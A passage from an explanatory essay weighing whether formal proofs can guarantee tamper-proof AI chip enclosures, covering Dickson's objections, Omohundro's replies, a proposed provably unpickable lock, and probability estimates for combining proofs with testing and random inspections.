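The assumption of finitely many states is also harder to defend for a device than for a program. A bit is 0 or 1, but a voltage can have any value in between, and Chypnosis uses a range of voltages that the digital description leaves out. A limited region with limited energy arguably has only finitely many distinguishable states, but a complete list of states would need an exact description of the attacker and their tools, which are outside the device.

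| Step in the argument | Finite machine with a complete description | Physical device |
|---|---|---|
| If the property is true, a proof exists | yes | only if the axioms settle the question |
| If no proof exists, some attack works | yes | no, the axioms may be incomplete |
| If a proof exists, no attack works | yes | only if the axioms are true of the device |

The last row matters most for the 2023 proposal, because the proposal would rely on proofs that people do find. The masked chips had valid proofs, and an attack still worked on them. There is still a good, if more modest, reason to want proofs, which is that a proof rules out every attack its axioms allow for and a test rules out only the attacks someone tried. This reason does not depend on Gödel's theorem, and it leaves the engineer responsible for the axioms.

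### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Dickson (2024) objects to the proposal more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that the physical world does not come with the complete set of rules that a formal proof needs.

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and verification cannot remove the rest.

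Dickson also argues that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone might have to simulate the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter objected that this is a straw man, because the proposals are about proving much narrower properties, such as that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens.

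The objection about complexity is weaker for a chip enclosure than for a virus, because engineers choose the enclosure's shape and materials and can keep it simple enough to analyse. Dickson's point about missing data applies more directly. A prover needs to know the actual condition of each enclosure, including any air bubbles in the resin and mesh lines that are too thin. Someone may also have sabotaged the device. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a demonstration in which a tiny hidden capacitor, charged by a rare instruction, eventually opens a backdoor in a chip. They suggest securing the factory and designing hardware that is easier to inspect.

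Replying to Dickson in the comments on the essay, Omohundro argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that matters here. The theory predicts experiments accurately up to energies of about 10^11 electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 and a focused ion beam typically uses about 30,000. An attack on a chip is therefore very unlikely to depend on unknown physics.

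But knowing the laws of physics does not mean we can calculate what they imply for a mesh in resin. Omohundro answers that engineers use layers of models, each justified by the one below. In chip design, the model of the digital circuit is justified by the physical layout, which is justified by the physics of materials. A proof also does not have to predict exactly what a system will do. For a weight on an ideal spring, the total energy stays constant, so a short calculation gives a limit on how far the weight can move.

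The same approach can handle uncertain measurements by calculating with ranges instead of exact numbers, but the ranges can become too wide to be useful. For any *x* between 0 and 1, the simplest method gives a range of −1 to 1 for *x* − *x*, although the answer is always 0. Omohundro expects AI theorem provers to find much narrower ranges.

Adversaries can attack the layers themselves. Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip, which cannot happen in the digital model. Similarly, a mechanical engineer's calculations about a steel beam are wrong if someone has tampered with the beam's manufacture. Omohundro concludes that the formal models must include the ways an adversary could break their assumptions.

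This reply accepts much of Dickson's argument. A model of the lower layer also rests on assumptions that an adversary may be able to break. Engineers could in principle continue down to the fundamental laws of physics, but nobody can calculate the behaviour of a whole chip from them. In practice, engineers stop at some layer and trust it. The designers whose sensors Chypnosis defeated had trusted the digital layer.

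Omohundro also accepts that a perfect guarantee is often impossible when chance is involved, and in those cases would aim for a proven limit on the probability of failure. The remaining disagreement is whether people can state assumptions complete enough to withstand an adversary searching for gaps. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort thinking directly about threats. A defender of proofs could answer that writing the model forces engineers to state their assumptions, which gives critics something definite to challenge.

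### An unpickable lock

Practical projects could settle some of these questions. In 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber published *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, which lists 14 kinds of project. They propose formal versions of the rules that mechanical and electrical engineers use, tamper-evident sensors and secure memory with proven properties, and a demonstration that an adversary with specified abilities cannot push some system into a specified unsafe state.

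Their most concrete suggestion is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Engineers would model the lock and the ways of picking it, and AI could then search for designs that no modelled method opens. A lock has few parts and no software, so it is a much easier case than an AI chip in an enclosure. The main difficulty still applies, because a locksmith may think of a method that the model omits, or use the small gaps that manufacturing leaves between the parts.

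One commenter called the lock a compact test of the whole approach and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that it would not succeed by the end of 2026. The commenter expected either that nobody would try or that the design, the manufacture or the lock itself would fail. Omohundro declined, saying that the list describes what people should do rather than predicting what they will do, and that he saw no huge barriers. Another commenter, who had worked in cryptography, said researchers in that field took decades to define much simpler ideas of security.

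### Proofs against specified attacks, with tests and inspections

In his comments on the essay, Omohundro describes a more modest goal than the 2023 paper's "every physically possible attack". He calls for designs that provably prevent "adversaries in a specified class" from violating specified safety criteria, such as keeping keys secret. Engineers would then rely on other measures for attacks outside that class.

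AI is making such theorems easier to write. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (2026) presents a way to protect software from alteration. Its author used two Claude models to help state and prove the results in Lean, then compared the first version of the paper with the formal one and made corrections. But the proofs still assume a particular threat model, as handwritten proofs would.

The value of a proof depends on how likely an attacker is to find a method outside its class. If *u* is the chance of that, then

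chance of failure ≤ *ε* + *u*

With an *ε* of one in a million and a *u* of 5%, the limit is about 5%. A better proof could reduce *ε* to one in a billion and hardly change the limit. To reduce *u*, engineers need to widen the class or gather evidence that attacks outside it rarely work.

Testing can supply some of that evidence. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time, though a state with a secret technique may succeed more often. A proof lets testers concentrate on its assumptions, such as the heat paths and the smallest hole an attacker could use, instead of trying every combination of drill and coolant.

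Designers can also combine different detectors, such as a mesh and a radio sensor. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past each one, and the two fail independently, the chance of getting past both is 0.25%. But if both trigger the same erasing circuit, and the attacker has a 1% chance of disabling that circuit, the attacker's overall chance of success rises to about 1.2%. A proof could help by showing which parts the detectors share.

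Inspections, by contrast, do not have to catch every intrusion. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and has secretly opened 100 of them. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one opened chip if they always recognise one, and a 78% chance if they recognise only half. A company that wants to train a large model has to open many more. If it has opened 1,000, inspectors who recognise only half need to examine just 60 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

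*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests supporting inspections with seals and with the video cameras that many data centres already have. It says that inspections can be only so thorough, and that hardware that prevents tampering would be better because fewer people would need to be trustworthy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for more research before placing more confidence in anti-tamper measures for AI hardware.

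Together, these measures could make large-scale secret tampering very risky for a company or a state, even if nobody can prove that an enclosure detects every attack. If an owner refused to let inspectors in, the restriction would depend on the enclosure alone.
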